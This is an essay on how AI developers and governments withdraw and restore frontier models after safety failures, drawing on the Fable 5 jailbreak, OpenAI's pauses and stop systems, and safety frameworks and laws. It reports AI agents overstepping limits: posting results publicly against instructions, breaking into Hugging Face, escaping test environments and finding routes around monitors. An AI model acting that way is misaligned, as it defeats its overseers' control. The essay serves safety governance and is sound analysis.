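Anthropic publicly argued that jailbreaks of Fable 5's safeguards would be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that its monitoring would quickly detect and stop successful attacks. This was more modest than claiming that nobody could get past the safeguards, which a narrow jailbreak would have disproved. To support the first claim, Anthropic cited thousands of hours of red-teaming by its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. To support the monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

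If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, the finding did not weaken the argument, because Anthropic had already examined and accepted this doubt. Its later tests support that description. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

These tests came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from the result. Its account had also changed. On 12 June it described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It may have learned more in between, but a government official had reason not to rely entirely on the first version. Anthropic also did not say in either statement whether its monitoring had noticed the Amazon researchers. That would have been useful evidence, because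 the argument for releasing Fable 5 depended partly on detecting attacks that got through.

The best outside evidence comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The same department issued the directive. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the old safeguards had failed. On the available evidence, the jailbreak probably didn't invalidate the safety case, although a detailed report from CAISI would be more convincing than Anthropic's summary.

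The government didn't have this evidence on 12 June. It had a credible report of a bypass in a model with exceptional cyber abilities, and a temporary response to an unresolved doubt can be reasonable. The form of the response is harder to defend. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, so a ban by nationality doesn't fit a concern about misuse in general. It fits a concern about foreign governments better, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit or impersonate an American. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners were already using with fewer safeguards and had no need to jailbreak.

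### What finer control over access would have changed

Anthropic could have kept some customers connected if it had known who they were, most simply from a list of organisations that had agreed to let only US nationals use the models. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They might have avoided a two-week outage if such a list had been ready.

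Doing the same for ordinary users of Fable 5 would have been much harder. Anthropic would have needed identity documents from everyone, and most people would dislike handing over a passport to use a chatbot. Business customers would have had to check their own employees and contractors, because Greenberg Traurig advised that the controls could also cover foreign nationals who used the model indirectly through company software. Non-Americans outside the United States would still have lost access.

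Restricting particular abilities would have been a better response to the jailbreak. Fable 5 already redirected some cybersecurity requests to a less powerful model, so Anthropic could have redirected all of them for a few days while it investigated. Most users would hardly have noticed. But this would not have satisfied the directive, which prohibited access to the model for any purpose.

A developer needs to be able to restrict access at least by organisation, country and type of task, because it can't predict which restriction an emergency will require. It should also talk to governments beforehand about which of these restrictions they would accept, since a precise control is of little use if a government's order doesn't allow for it.

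Fable 5 was in some respects easy to withdraw. It had been available for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still running. The same order would have caused far more disruption a year later.

### Conditions for return to service

Before releasing a model, a developer should decide what it will require to return the model to service after a withdrawal. Otherwise customers will press for a quick return while the people who understand the fault are still working on it.

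The developer needs to find the cause of the failure, not just reproduce it. If a jailbreak works because the classifier can't read one kind of disguised text, the developer should look for other disguises that have the same effect. If it can't find the cause, it may still be able to return the model with the affected feature removed, but it has to show that the failure could not have happened without that feature.

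It also has to repair the claim that failed and support it with new evidence. A high success rate against the reported attack isn't enough by itself. The invented company's jailbreak added 4.9 percentage points to the 0.1% of attempts that already got through. Suppose a new classifier stops some of those extra successes:

| Share of the extra successes stopped | Share of attempts that get through | Expected harms per year |
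|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.15% | 0.3 |
| 97% | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.59% | 1.2 |

Attackers will change the jailbreak once it stops working, so a result of 99% against the version first reported may lead the company to overestimate its safety margin. If the classifier stops only 90% of the successes from altered versions, the safety case fails again. The company should therefore ask testers who know how the classifier works to find variations before it decides to return the model.

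Some of those testers should be independent. The developer's engineers have just spent days or weeks on the repair and want it to succeed, and customers have little reason to trust a company that assesses itself. Independent testers need enough access and time to find a fault, and permission to publish their conclusions.

Finally, the developer should bring the model back in stages, so that a mistake affects fewer people. However, a first stage with no successful misuse is only weak evidence that the repair worked. If the invented company readmits 10% of its users for two weeks, it can expect only about eight serious attempts at misuse. Even if the repair has failed completely and 5% of attempts still get through, there is about a 67% chance that none of those attempts will succeed. Most of the evidence about rare attacks therefore has to come from deliberate testing.

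### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic largely met the first condition, because it obtained Amazon's report, reproduced the results and compared them with other models' results. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said that the rest yielded too little detail to help an attacker. It gave no such figure for variations on the technique. Anthropic maintained that the original safeguards were sound, so it was repairing a minor weakness, and the missing figure matters less than it would after a serious jailbreak. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report further jailbreaks once the model was available again.

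CAISI's tests provided a check from outside the company. They weren't wholly separate from the dispute, since the Commerce Department was deciding whether to lift its own restrictions, but the department had no obvious reason to overstate how well the safeguards worked.

The return was partly staged. Approved US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went straight back to the public worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It makes sense that Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, because its users were few and known. Some subscription plans initially included Fable 5 for only half of their weekly usage limit, but Anthropic didn't present this as a safety measure.

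The repair caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Within days, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to make the classifier more precise. If the jailbreak was as harmless as Anthropic said, the repair made the product worse for many programmers and added very little safety.

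Technical evidence may not have been the only reason the withdrawal ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress", and mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and to share information about significant jailbreaks. These promises may improve later releases, but they don't show that Fable 5 had become safer. A developer in this position should ask at the outset for written conditions for ending the restriction, so that it knows what to work on.

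### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a more demanding precedent. MCAS, a flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying and ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. A few weeks later, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react quickly and correctly, without adequately considering how many alarms they would face at once. The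 revised manual relied on much the same assumption. An AI developer can make the same mistake by responding to a jailbreak with a restriction that depends on the safeguard that just failed.

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, with the FAA issuing its order on 13 March 2019. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the MCAS flight-control software so that it compared readings from two sensors, activated only once per event and couldn't overpower the pilots. The FAA also required rewiring, new pilot training, and a test flight for each stored aircraft before it carried passengers. It published its proposed requirements for public comment, and European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews. Europe allowed flights again in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger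 flights until January 2023.

The grounding of the MAX lasted about 30 times as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5. Much of the difference is reasonable, since hundreds of people had died in the MAX, while Anthropic knew of no harmful result from the jailbreak. But Boeing's engineers could also offer stronger evidence that their repair worked, because they could trace the fault to particular lines of logic and show that the new software would not repeat it. Anthropic could only measure how often its classifier worked, because nobody can list all the prompts that might get past it. AI developers therefore have reason to test more after a repair and to keep testing after the model returns, even though they can make the repair much faster.

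The later history of the 737 MAX shows that a return to service can leave faults outside the repaired system undetected. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because of a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS. Regulators had examined MCAS for 20 months, but that work gave them little evidence about whether the factory fitted every bolt.

### OpenAI's pauses

A developer can withdraw a model from its own staff with much less disruption than from the public, and can learn from doing so before the public is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains what went wrong with the internal model that the company paused and then restored to limited use. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. But it kept trying when it met an obstacle and sometimes got around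 the limits on what it could do. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own work.

During the pause, OpenAI found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. OpenAI also built a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, since each step may seem acceptable on its own. The monitor can stop the model until a user has checked what it is doing.

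To test the repair, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. Basing the test on real failures was sensible, though OpenAI noted that the model didn't always repeat the same behaviour. Some of the severity ratings look too low. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it happened to time out. OpenAI described no outside test of the repair.

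OpenAI's later pauses also affected training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research systems for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed individual workloads before letting them resume, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this, its largest planned run was still on hold and many workloads were waiting for more secure environments. The company said it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

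New rules came with the resumption. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that caused it. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Help Net Security.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It published its guidelines on safety documentation for training during this pause, on 28 September. For a run that has already stopped, completing the documentation is in effect a condition for return to service. The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause with experiments that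 remove or rerun parts of the training, and the company should publish what they find.

Commentators mostly welcomed the proposal but wanted to see it in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but still might not be enough. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, only three days after publishing the guidelines, so the restart may not have been based on a complete safety case.

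The evidence about the technical repairs is better. OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environment, and they found unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the live internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it fixed these problems and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is fairly narrow, because a capable agent might find a way out that isn't trivial. But a test that finds serious faults is more credible than one that finds none, and OpenAI had made the faults public.

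By December 2026 most of what the two companies had stopped was running again:

| What stopped | When | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to Fable 5 | 12 June | Restored from 1 July |
| Access to Mythos 5 | 12 June | Restored from 26 June, at first for approved US organisations |
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | Before 20 July | Limited access restored |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | Resumed, then paused again in September |
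| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use | September, for 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Still held back on 18 November |

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so it had no customers to move to a fallback. According to thezvi, the company hopes to train later models from the same base. Each of those models will need its own evidence.

Even a pause in training can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI complained its pause had done this, and that the company didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared rules requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level of ability. Such rules would reduce the pressure to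 resume early, provided someone outside the companies checked the proof.

Outside checks have lagged behind OpenAI's return to training. On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the repairs. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than OpenAI's chief executive,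 Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could work against the company without being caught, so its conclusions will arrive long after the training they concern has resumed.

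## Who decides, and whether the plan binds

Outside assessors can tell the public that a model is unsafe, but only someone with authority over the servers can switch it off. A developer should decide in advance who that person is and whether the plan requires them to act or only allows it. Arguing about this after a serious jailbreak uses up the time available to respond, which may be 11 days or only a few hours.

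### Automatic and human stops

A nuclear reactor can shut itself down without waiting for an operator. When a sensor reading, such as pressure or temperature, crosses a set point, the protection system of a typical pressurised-water reactor cuts the power to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Many plants have four sensors for each quantity and shut down the reactor when at least two read past the set point, so one broken sensor can't trigger a shutdown by itself or prevent one that is needed.

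On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops unless they fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that workstation. The worker doesn't need a measurement or a manager's permission to pull the cord, only a reason to think something is wrong.

The automatic trip suits dangers that engineers have foreseen and can measure, especially when people would react too slowly, while the cord suits faults that nobody has defined in advance. An AI developer will face both kinds of problem. A company with a time budget of 2.6 hours needs something like the trip. The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off in April 2025 needed something like the cord. They had an impression but no failed test, and the company released the update anyway.

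OpenAI introduced its own version of the trip for research computers in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how the system does this. Every request a job sends to a model must include the job's identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that job. To stop a job, a monitoring system signals Control Room to mark it as terminated, and the job then gets no further output from the model. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier approvals to cope with the volume of requests.

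If Control Room itself fails, every request is refused, just as the reactor's rods drop when their magnets lose power. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case. If a case is invalidated, OpenAI could therefore, in principle, stop all the jobs that depend on it without searching for them.

Such a design is harder to justify for a public service. A researcher whose job is stopped by mistake loses some work, but a hospital that loses its model may be unable to sort its messages. Raj reports that OpenAI's public service is more centralised and already has systems for taking models down. A developer could let such systems impose a mild restriction automatically and leave full withdrawal to people, except where the possible harm is too great to wait for a human decision.

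Some of OpenAI's research stops need no human decision. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. In other cases, the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor gives the instruction, so a fast stop hardly helps if a manager takes six hours to give it.

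### How many people can stop a model

Suppose the invented company asks five senior people to look at each serious alarm. Each of them would recognise a real failure 70% of the time and would mistake a false alarm for a real failure 2% of the time. If they judge independently, the result depends heavily on how many of them must agree:

| Who must agree to stop the model | Chance of stopping for a real failure | Chance of stopping for a false alarm |
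|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.4% |
| Any three | 84% | Under 0.01% |
| All five | 17% | Practically none |
| One named person, acting alone | 70% | 2% |

If 20 false alarms a year reach this group, the company will stop its model needlessly about twice a year when any one member can stop it, but only about once in 13 years when two must agree. The company could therefore let any one member restrict the model but require two to withdraw it.

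Few companies would write down a rule that all five must agree, but a company can end up with one in practice if nobody wants to act without the others' support. The real figures will also be less favourable than those in the table. Colleagues look at the same data, talk to each other and work for the same chief executive, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. At least one of the five should have a different source of information and a boss who isn't responsible for sales.

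The company also has to be able to reach these people. If a single decision-maker answers within an hour 90% of the time, adding two equally reachable deputies raises the chance of reaching someone to 99.9%, provided one person's absence doesn't make the others' more likely. Authority should pass to the next person after a fixed time, such as 15 minutes, without anyone having to declare the first one absent. The deputies also need working passwords. The plan should specify a default action in case nobody answers. Under OpenAI's rule for its research systems, for example, staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

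A plan should name roles and keep a current list of who holds them, because organisations change. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relies on the Financial Times, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. Its head of safety had also recently left. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity may well do this work better inside their own departments, but any plan that told staff to call the preparedness team or the former head of safety would have needed new contacts immediately.

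### The roles of executives, boards and outsiders

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone they designate makes every final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but it cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

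A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. If a danger develops quickly, the advisory group can handle a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership.

This structure, shown in the last row of the table above, can be quick because only one person has to be convinced. But a real failure is missed whenever that person misjudges the evidence. The board is a check on this, but directors who learn of a problem days later can't do much about the harm in between. Boards are better suited to approving the triggers beforehand, hearing about every use of them, and deciding when a withdrawn model may return. OpenAI's newer training guidelines spread the power to stop more widely by giving each senior reviewer a veto, but they don't cover deployment.

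The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 have no veto, but they can influence the company through what they publish. Under the terms that the research group Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how such removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

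Of the other three assessors, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These arrangements should improve the evidence behind later safety cases, but they would be of limited use in an emergency unless OpenAI also agreed to treat an assessor's urgent warning as a trigger. An assessor could then start the planned response without having the power to run the company.

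### The argument for binding commitments

The argument for deciding in advance, and being bound by the decision, has three premises: withdrawing a model hurts the company, the prospect of that harm distorts people's judgement at the time, and a company can write adequate rules beforehand. If all three are true, a company that promises only to use its judgement will tend to leave a dangerous model running for too long.

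When a company withdraws a model, it loses income and customers' trust, and customers lose a service they may have built their work around. Hardly anyone disputes these losses, but people disagree about how much safer withdrawal makes the world. If a developer withdraws its model while its rivals carry on, attackers may switch to a rival's model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, leaving the world hardly safer despite the developer's losses.

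This objection is strongest when rivals' models offer the same dangerous help, and the company should then take it into account in its response. But it is easy to exaggerate. Suppose the jailbreak is expected to cause 10 serious harms a year, and 60% of them would move to other models after a withdrawal. The withdrawal would still prevent four a year, eight times the total that the company's safety case allows. Much less of the harm will move if the model can do something that no rival's model can.

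A company can also pause training for weeks without losing its competitive position. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and again in September, yet by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, its most capable models for cybersecurity tasks up to then. Withdrawing a main product for months would be a much harder test.

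OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every developer had the same exception, each could cite a less careful rival to justify lowering its own requirements. Shared rules, which OpenAI has called for, would be a better solution. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that they can monitor a system well enough before it passes the first threshold.

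Executives' judgement can be distorted even when they are honest. They hear from angry customers and can see income fall by the hour, whereas the people a jailbreak might harm are strangers who don't yet know they are at risk. In the invented company's earlier figures, where a day of mild restriction counts as one unit of loss, withdrawing the model during a real jailbreak prevents 13.4 more units of harm a day than restricting it does, and adds nine units of disruption. If executives overrate the disruption by half, they will count it as 13.5 units and keep the restricted model running even if they are certain that the jailbreak is real.

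Binding rules are crude, as critics usually object. The people who face the problem know much more than whoever chose a threshold a year earlier, and a threshold can require a drastic response to a trivial event. The harm can sometimes be measured. The invented company's weekly test will wrongly reach its breach level about once every four years, and the company will then restrict a feature for no good reason. That seems acceptable if it lets the company act promptly when the failure is real. A company whose thresholds would shut down its service every month should change them before an emergency occurs.

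When new information arrives, the rules could also let managers respond more severely than the plan requires, but let them respond less severely only if someone independent agrees, with written reasons. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks is similar in that reviewers may raise a calculated grade but not lower it.

The last premise, that adequate rules can be written beforehand, is the most doubtful. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update, so it could hardly have set a threshold for it. Listing more failures in advance would help, but no list will include all of them.

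A company can write a rule for responding to a failed safety case without foreseeing the cause. It could promise to restrict the model within three days if it can no longer support the top claim of its safety case, and to withdraw the model if it still can't support the claim a week later. This rule would apply to a jailbreak, a faulty test or a problem that nobody has imagined. But someone has to admit that the claim is no longer supported, so that declaration shouldn't be left to the managers responsible for the product.

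On balance, the case for a binding default of this kind is strong, and the case for binding numerical thresholds is weaker because good numbers are scarce. But a commitment restrains a company only if the company can't easily change it. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, subject to the board, so the people the rules are meant to restrain can largely rewrite them. For its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days after making them. A company could therefore relax a rule on the first day of an 11-day emergency and tell the public after it ends. A firmer commitment would let a company tighten its rules immediately, but any relaxation would take effect only, say, 60 days after the company published it.

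### What developers promise about a model already in use

OpenAI's main framework covers the decision to release a model in much more detail than the decision to reverse a release. A model that reaches the capability level OpenAI calls High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. If OpenAI later finds reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". That review could end in a withdrawal, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to one or set a deadline. When the advisory group recommends further action, it aims to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable for most failures, although people could cite it to argue for delay.

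OpenAI's framework treats some changes after release as new decisions. If OpenAI lets customers train a model further, releases its weights or adds significant features, and the existing reports no longer fit the model, it has to go through the process again. This covers cases where OpenAI itself causes an assumption to lapse. It is less clear what happens when attackers or users cause the lapse.

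OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 comes closer to a contingency plan. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI documents why the risks are acceptable and records reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification "may no longer hold". The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommended recording such conditions. For models covered by European law, OpenAI also updates its report to reflect anything that has materially undermined the justification, such as further training, a riskier use or a serious incident. It considers whether its most capable models need an updated report every six months in any case. The published text doesn't connect the recorded conditions to particular actions, so a reader can't tell which would lead OpenAI to withdraw a model.

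The two documents also define severe harm differently. The older framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A failure could therefore require a response under the newer document but fall below the older one's threshold. OpenAI should tell its staff which definition to follow in an emergency, and the lower threshold is the safer choice.

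Anthropic once made a much more definite promise, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered models that turned out to need stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide immediately. The chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending certain requests to a less capable model. If these were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold. It could bring back the original model once the required standard was met.

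This promise had a trigger, a sequence of responses, a fallback and a condition for return to service. Its main weakness was that it applied only to a threshold breach. Other events can also invalidate a safety case, such as the discrediting of a test, and the promise didn't clearly cover them.

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, moved away from firm promises of this kind. Anthropic continued to assess dangerous abilities and describe its safeguards, and it added regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety work. It separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It dropped its earlier commitment to stop developing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell short, and made any such delay depend partly on whether it had a significant lead over competitors.

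Anthropic's main reason was that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped and less careful ones continued. It also pointed out that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards without help from governments.

Critics could reply that competitors are usually close, so a commitment that depends on having a large lead will seldom apply, and that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. Both sides have a point, but Anthropic's reasons apply better to training than to deployment. A company that stops training may fall behind its competitors permanently. One that replaces a faulty model with its predecessor for two weeks loses much less, and it removes a danger that its own product created. Anthropic could have relaxed its commitment on training and kept the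 one on deployment.

Other developers' frameworks differ in how plainly they commit to withdrawing a model. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that if leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, it would shut the system down until it had a more targeted response. This is an unusually plain promise, although xAI alone judges what is unjustifiable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for updating safety cases and safeguards when monitoring after release shows a need, and for a company governance body to review important updates, but updating a safety case doesn't in itself take a model out of use.

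Meta built its 2025 framework around the decision to release. Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, and would not release one that posed a high risk until it had reduced that risk. This emphasis makes sense for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because it can do little to withdraw them afterwards. The framework gives less guidance for models that Meta runs on its own service, where it could still act after release.

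### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the document, much of which dated from 2023. OpenAI said the break-in at Hugging Face was only part of the reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also links the decision to Astra's cyber abilities.

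In the 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the level it calls Critical, and that it would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified matching safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and described the stronger safeguards this required. OpenAI had paused much of its work on Astra in August until that work could meet a tougher security standard. It therefore acted broadly in the spirit of the framework, but apparently set the new standard outside it.

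By late November, there was no clear sign that OpenAI had published a new version of its framework. Thezvi's account shows that OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-6.2 models still placed them at the High and Critical levels. This suggests that the old structure remained in use, though a rewritten framework might keep the same labels. In September, OpenAI was also still working on a separate framework to codify its safety documentation for training. For now, staff have to combine a 2025 policy with standards announced in later posts. That may work well on an ordinary day, but people in a hurry need one document they know is current.

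### Laws that can compel a withdrawal

The European Union has the most explicit legal power over general-purpose models. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models) if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, and can accept binding commitments instead.

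From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an evaluation and a dialogue are likely to take far longer than 11 days, and the Commission's power covers only the European market, so a developer can't rely on this procedure when it needs an urgent decision.

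The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more useful in the early days of a failure, because it requires the company to act on its own judgement. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks stop being acceptable, or soon will, the developer must take suitable measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter in 2025, and Meta refused. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. But each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and lenient criteria would weaken the whole commitment.

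California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they respond to critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a level of risk at which developers must withdraw a model from the market or give any official the power to order a recall.

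SB 53 can still make a company's own promise binding. If a developer publishes a framework in which it promises to withdraw a model under certain conditions, and then doesn't, it may have broken the law. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that California requires. In it, OpenAI promises to investigate incidents and, if necessary, contain them, which leaves a court little to enforce about withdrawal. The law may even encourage companies to word their frameworks vaguely, so that they have fewer specific commitments to break.

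New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports and doesn't create a general power to recall a model.

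Governments can also use laws that weren't written for this purpose, as they did with the export-control directive against Fable 5. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court to order safeguards. The allegations concern testing more than public deployment, but if the state succeeds, a judge could impose conditions that no AI statute contains. A developer should therefore plan who will carry out a legal order and how, even if it intends to challenge the order.

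### Plans that outsiders can't see

In late 2025, an independent review by the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' published frameworks between 8% and 35%. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they organise responsibility for them. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably just by copying one another. Most had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified which AI capabilities would lead them to pause development.

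These percentages depend on which criteria were chosen and how they were weighted, so a score of 35% doesn't mean a company is 35% safe. The gaps that nearly all the companies share are more informative than the ranking. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, in which outside experts give companies letter grades, noted a similar lack of numerical thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, finds the document better organised than its predecessor but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance.

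All of these judgements depend heavily on what companies publish, and a company may have a plan it hasn't published. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which contains procedures for judging how severe an incident is and deciding which teams to notify, but that plan isn't public. The document is also only a public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Code. OpenAI may therefore have a rule for withdrawing a model even though its public documents don't contain one.

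Outsiders also can't assume that the unpublished plan is adequate. A company may have good reasons to keep parts of it secret, since attackers could use details such as the exact threshold for an alarm or the names of the people on duty. But a developer can publish the plan's general structure without helping anyone attack the model: the kinds of event that would lead to a withdrawal, the role with authority to order it, the longest time it may take, and the conditions for returning the model to service.

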